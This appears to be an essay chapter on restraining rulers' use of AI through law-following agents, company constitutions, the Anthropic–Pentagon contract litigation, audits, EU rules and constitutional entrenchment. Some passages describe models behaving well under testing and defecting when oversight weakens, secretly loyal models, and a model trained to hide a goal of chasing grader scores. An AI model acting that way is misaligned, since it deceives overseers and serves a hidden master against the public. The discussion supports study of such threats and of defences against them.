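A legislature that votes for a dividend can later vote to end it, and a ruler with obedient machines might be able to end it without a vote. Some researchers, developers and lawmakers therefore want to restrict what people in power can do with AI. The restrictions would go into the AI, into government contracts for using it, or into public law. Every restriction needs somebody to enforce it, and it protects the powerless only if the people it restrains cannot easily remove it.

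### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when their user or owner orders them to break it. They use "agents" to mean systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which serves its owner loyally and breaks the law whenever that helps. Human henchmen sometimes hesitate because they might go to prison, a risk that software doesn't face.

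A law-following agent would do most of what a minister asked. It could draft a bill to cut Universal Credit, because proposing a law is legal, but it would not stop anyone's payments before Parliament had passed the bill. It would also refuse to destroy evidence, tap opponents' phones without a warrant, or keep working for a government that had lost an election and would not leave office.

No agent could follow every rule in every country. O'Keefe explained in an earlier series of forum posts, beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*, that an agent would need to follow only a defined set of laws. A set meant to protect the powerless might include constitutional rights, the criminal law and the legal limits on officials, but leave out parking rules. One reader objected that an AI that did what people wanted would already follow any obviously good law. That may be true when the AI serves everybody,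 but it doesn't protect the others when the AI serves one person who wants to rob them.

Agents would often have to act without knowing whether an order was legal. They could estimate how a court would rule, as lawyers do, but refusing only orders that were more likely illegal than not would be a weak safeguard. Under that rule, an agent that saw a 30% chance that Robodebt was illegal would have gone ahead with it.

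A better rule would also count the cost of each mistake. Suppose that carrying out an illegal order does ten times as much harm as holding up a legal one, and let p be the chance that the order is illegal. The agent should hold the order up when

10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. At 30% it would stop and ask for a ruling from a court. If its designers had treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the letters would have gone out. So whoever chooses that ratio decides much of how well the agent protects people.

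O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any government power. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make this obedience last, because a model might comply during testing and stop when oversight weakens. The owner could also retrain the model after it passed the test. Inspectors whom the owner could not dismiss would therefore have to check every new version.

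Rulers who control the legislature can get around the safeguard more easily by making the abuse legal, as Louisiana's delegates did in 1898. Defenders of the proposal can answer that changing the law takes time and happens in public. The officials behind Robodebt never asked for a change in the law, presumably because an open request might have failed. An agent could also refuse to carry out a statute that violated the constitution, though it would have little basis for refusing once the same rulers had chosen the judges. Law-following AI is therefore a better defense against people who break the law to gain power than against those who already make it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step.

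### Rules that developers write

Some developers already tell their models to refuse some requests that the law allows. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls Claude's constitution, which it uses in training. The company shares the worry that AI could replace the helpers people have needed to seize power. It wants Claude to count as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic."

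Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it by methods widely seen as fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This partly answers the objection about captured legislatures, but it means a model must judge which governments are legitimate, and many people would not want a private company's product to do that.

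In the Model Spec, the document that sets out rules for its models, OpenAI promises not to allow them to be used for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". This is mainly a commitment about what OpenAI will permit, whereas Anthropic's rule is an instruction to the model that applies against Anthropic too.

In both cases the company enforces its own rules and can rewrite them at any time. Publishing the rules helps because outsiders can notice when one is removed. They can't see as easily whether the company still trains its models on the published rules, or whether it has made a version for one customer that follows different ones. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The refusal rates that researchers have measured may not apply to those specialized models.

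### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

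In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that surveillance law predates AI and does not address what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold a great deal of information about ordinary people that nobody has had time to read, and AI could read all of it.

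The Pentagon mainly argued that the elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment within the law. Officials also feared that a restricted model might fail them during an operation. One said Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission if it needed an exception. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that one supplying essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

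Both sides had a point. Few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose a country's wars. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the government has a large say in what the law means and the people under surveillance have no part in the negotiation.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk, a label that bars suppliers from sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within a week, the government formally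 designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Was the government punishing the company for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it acted because the contract talks had failed |
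| Did Anthropic count as a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about sabotage by an adversary | Yes, and bad intentions are not required |
| Should the company have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, the matter was urgent |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Anthropic about a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

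The judges in Washington ruled on a law with different wording. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

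On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

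Anthropic kept its two limits, and says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. It was able to refuse partly because the government still wanted to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at cybersecurity. Officials were discussing how to use it during the lawsuits, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A smaller company with an ordinary product might have given in by the deadline.

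But the limits did little to restrain the Pentagon, because it could go to other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the agreement did not provide the protection OpenAI claimed. In May the Pentagon signed up a group of other companies for what it called "lawful operational use", according to the German broadcaster DW. As of July, the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its contracts with eight companies, according to the Office of Senator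 Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The public therefore has no way to check whether those contracts contain strong limits. If they do, Anthropic's stand may have helped to put them there.

*Perfectly Transparent*, by drew337494, quotes published answers in which OpenAI said that its contract refers to the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so the limits would remain even if the government changed those laws. That would protect better against a captured legislature than a promise to follow whatever the law becomes. But OpenAI would still have to notice a violation and be willing to enforce the contract against its own customer, after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

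The Washington ruling also makes law-following AI riskier to sell. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. A model that refused orders it judged illegal would have the same kind of restriction, and the department giving the orders would usually consider them legal. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former officials argued in a court filing that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Congress could solve this by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, since a supplier could hardly be considered a risk for obeying that requirement.

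### Finding hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in their report on AI-enabled coups, also worry that a developer, a spy or a senior official could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The model would pass its tests and behave normally for years while ministries and armies used it, until that person needed it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties before anyone deploys them in important roles.

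Auditors could check a model for secret loyalties by searching its training data, giving it staged chances to act on them, and examining its internal workings. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a trial of this kind of audit on a model deliberately trained to have a concealed goal, which was to get high scores from the software that graded its answers. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had the model itself and its training data succeeded. The fourth failed because it could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can. This was one model with a fairly harmless goal, and someone planning a coup would hide the evidence more carefully. But the experiment suggests that an audit would achieve little unless the developer has to hand over its data.

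A government would be the obvious body to demand that access, but Rose Hadshar told the interviewer Qureshi that audits might weaken companies as a check on the government, even as they stopped a company from staging a coup. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its models if a president used them to seize power, and a thorough audit would find it. The Pentagon said it feared something like this from Anthropic, although it later dropped the claim that the company could reach models already in use. A secret off switch would also protect the public poorly, because people would have to trust unelected executives to use it well. Auditors who reported to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive branch would be safer than either a secret switch or auditors who reported to the executive branch alone.

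The three researchers also recommend giving many people access to highly capable models, so that no small group gets far ahead. Courts, opposition parties and journalists with good AI could check a government's claims and notice a plot sooner. But developers and governments have reasons to restrict access, since the same models can help criminals attack computer systems. Institutions may also depend on the people they are supposed to check for their access to AI. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government through the General Services Administration, which belongs to the executive branch. When Trump gave his order the following February, the agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform. Legislators and judges who want AI to help them oversee a president should buy it directly rather than through the executive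 branch.

For armed forces, the report recommends AI that follows the law and is not controlled by any single person. Suppose a plotter has a 30% chance of gaining control of any one military AI system. If the army has four independent systems and the plot needs all of them, the chance of success falls from 30% to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if all four run on the same company's model, one hidden loyalty could corrupt them together, and the chance goes back to 30%. Buying from several companies therefore protects against a plot better than dividing up the commands does.

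Rules limiting how the powerful use AI last longer in a statute than in an internal policy. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Rights against automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives rights to people like Amsterdam's welfare applicants. It treats AI that helps decide whether someone gets, keeps or has to repay public benefits as high-risk. Article 27 requires a public body to assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, which staff will oversee it, and how people can complain. The body must then send the results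 to the national authority that supervises AI. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

An explanation would have greatly helped Robodebt's victims, many of whom couldn't tell where their debts came from. A letter describing the averaging would have shown them the mistake. The assessment is a weaker protection, because a public body has to notify the authority but doesn't need its approval. A determined ministry could describe the harm accurately and carry on. Amsterdam's officials did stop, but they also had to answer to an elected council.

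These rights have also been easy to postpone, even though nobody attacked the rights of benefit claimants in principle. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Before anyone had been able to use the rights, lawmakers moved the date to December 2, 2027, through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden on businesses. That delays Article 27 directly and probably delays Article 86 in practice, since that right depends on the same category of systems. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring many of their older systems into line. The Act also leaves out AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, where a seizure of power would be most likely to begin.

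Britain is no longer in the EU, so none of this helps the claimant on Universal Credit. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that Britain does belong to, has a treaty on AI that might eventually help. It opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. Governments that ratify it agree to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges, and to give people remedies when AI violates their human rights.

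The convention covers the right dangers but leaves enforcement to the governments it is supposed to restrain. They report to one another, and no international court hears complaints under it. National defense is outside its scope, governments need not apply it to their national security work, and each government may choose how to deal with private companies. A government can leave after about three months' notice. The convention could embarrass a government that still cared about its reputation, and lawyers could cite it in national courts.

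### Clauses that no majority can repeal

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to undo than an ordinary law. Germany has one of the strongest examples. Two thirds of the legislature could change any part of Germany's 1919 constitution, and in March 1933, with Communist members under arrest or in hiding, a majority of that size let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, still allows most amendments by two thirds of both houses, but Article 79(3) forbids any that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and make Germany a democratic and social state.

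The Federal Constitutional Court has used those two articles to protect poor people. In 2010 it held that they guarantee everyone the means for a decent minimum existence, and that parliament must calculate the amount using a transparent and realistic method. Parliament presumably could not abolish that right even by amending the constitution. In 2012 the court applied it to asylum seekers, whose payments had stayed the same since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30%. It found the payments plainly too low and ordered an immediate increase.

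Asylum seekers cannot vote in German elections, and many are not allowed to work at first, so they had almost no leverage of their own. The ruling is better evidence for the power of law than anything in the history of the American South. But the judges relied on officials who are used to obeying them, so we can't infer from the ruling how the court would fare against a government that needed nobody.

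A future government could also try to change the court instead of the clause. Until December 2024, an ordinary law fixed many of the court's basic features, including the length of its judges' terms, so a simple majority could have altered them. After watching governments in Poland and Hungary take control of their courts, German parties moved those features into the Basic Law, where changing them requires a two-thirds majority. Voters could still replace the whole Basic Law, since Article 146 provides for a new constitution that the German people freely adopt.

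A country that wanted to entrench protections against AI-assisted rule could forbid any one person from having sole command of its automated forces, and guarantee a minimum income and the right to challenge any automated decision in court. It would be wise to do this while soldiers, officials and workers could still make a government regret breaking the rules. The same clause adopted later might have nobody to enforce it, like the Fifteenth Amendment in 1903.

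### Does binding the future freeze present injustice?

Entrenching a rule may entrench an injustice. The framers of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred changing the Constitution to let Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Its supporters would have described it as protecting existing rights. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant.

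AI could make this problem worse. Hadshar told Qureshi that powerful actors might one day use AI systems to enforce agreements forever, such as a deal to divide the world's resources among themselves. People can usually get around an entrenched clause eventually, because judges reinterpret it, officials stop enforcing it or a revolution overturns it. None of this would be possible if machines enforced the clause exactly as written. Even ordinary law-following AI could have a milder version of this effect. In 2015, for example, it would have applied the Dutch rule on repaying childcare benefits to every parent, because the courts still accepted that rule as the law.

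Defenders of entrenchment reply that not all entrenched rules close off future choices. The amendment of 1861 would have stopped later majorities from helping enslaved people. A clause that protects free elections, independent courts and the right to organize gives people the means to correct whatever else is wrong. Minimum standards are also less dangerous than fixed arrangements. The German right to a decent existence lets parliament pay more than the minimum and requires it to reconsider the amount as prices and living standards change.

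This answers most of the objection, but people will still disagree about which rules to protect. Property is the hardest case, because an entrenched right to it could keep a ruler from seizing a pensioner's savings but could also let the owners of AI block the taxes that support everyone else. People outside the country would have no say. It therefore seems safest to entrench a short list of procedures and minimum standards, leave taxes and property to ordinary politics, and require a public review of the list about every ten years. Doing nothing is also risky, because if AI does concentrate power, a few people may settle the same questions later without consulting anyone else.

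A citizens' assembly could carry out such a review. Its members are ordinary people chosen by lot to reflect the population. They hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. Lobbyists cannot know in advance who the members will be, and members don't need donations because they don't run for office. People on benefits have the same chance of a seat as anyone else, which is rarely true of a parliament.

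France held one of the best-studied citizens' assemblies in 2019 and 2020. It asked 150 people for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to voters or to the officials who write regulations. *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet et al., 2022), which drew on observations of the sessions, found that the organizers and experts had considerable influence but left the members free to choose. The members reached broad agreement but did not win much support from the wider public, which had not sat through the discussions.

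The assembly made 149 proposals, and Macron rejected three of them immediately. One was a 4% tax on the dividends of companies that paid out more than €10 million a year, which Macron said would discourage investment. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. Giraudet and colleagues concluded that governments should commit more firmly in advance to how they will handle an assembly's proposals. A law could, for example, require a referendum on any recommendation that three quarters of the members supported. Without such a law, an assembly that proposed taxing the owners of AI would depend on the government to take up the idea after the members had gone home.
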